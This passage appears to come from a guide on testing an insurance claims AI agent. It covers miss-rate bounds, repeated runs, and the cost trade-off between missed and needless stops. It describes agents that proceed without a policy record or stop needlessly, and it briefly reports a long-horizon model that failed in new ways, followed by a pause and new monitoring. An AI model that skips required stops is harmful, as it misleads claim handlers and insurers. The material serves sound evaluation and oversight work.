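A single miss raises the upper limit on the miss rate to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% after 300 trials. If an outage affects 300 claims, a 1% miss rate would mean that the agent makes about three recommendations without a policy record. The insurer should calculate the limit separately for each stop condition, because 300 successful stops at the €5,000 limit are not evidence that the agent will stop when dates conflict.

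The trials also have to be different claims. Running one claim 300 times only measures how reliably the agent handles that claim. Some repetition is still useful, because a model can answer the same claim differently each time. In SteerBench-Work, with reasoning switched off, DeepSeek V4 Pro's majority answer over five attempts was right in 93.4% of scenarios, but all five attempts were right in only 79.2%. The insurer could run each claim five times, count it as failed if any run fails, and use the number of distinct claims as n.

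The paired score alone isn't enough to choose between agents, because it weights both errors equally. In the earlier cost example, sending a claim to review without its policy record costs €2,570 more than stopping, while a needless stop costs €90 more than an ordinary review. Suppose agent A misses 20% of the stops it should make and stops needlessly on 1% of other claims, while agent B misses none but stops needlessly on 10%.

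| | Paired score | Extra cost per 1,000 claims if 1% should stop | If 50% should stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | About 79% | €6,000 | €257,000 |
| Agent B | 90% | €8,900 | €4,500 |

Agent B has the better paired score, but it costs more than agent A in normal operation, when the agent should stop on few claims. During an outage, agent A costs far more. A harness that reliably blocks recommendations made without a policy record would remove most of agent A's disadvantage, so the insurer should compare the agents with that harness in place and on the mix of claims it expects.

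Tests written in advance won't cover every fault. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use, despite earlier testing. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

Testing of the claims agent should likewise begin with a few hundred real claims, each of which a handler also works through independently. Afterwards, handlers should keep checking a random sample of completed claims for missed stops and a sample of stopped claims for false stops. Every error they find becomes a new pair. The insurer should hide some pairs from the people who adjust the agent's instructions, and rerun the full set whenever the model, the instructions, the tools or the harness changes.
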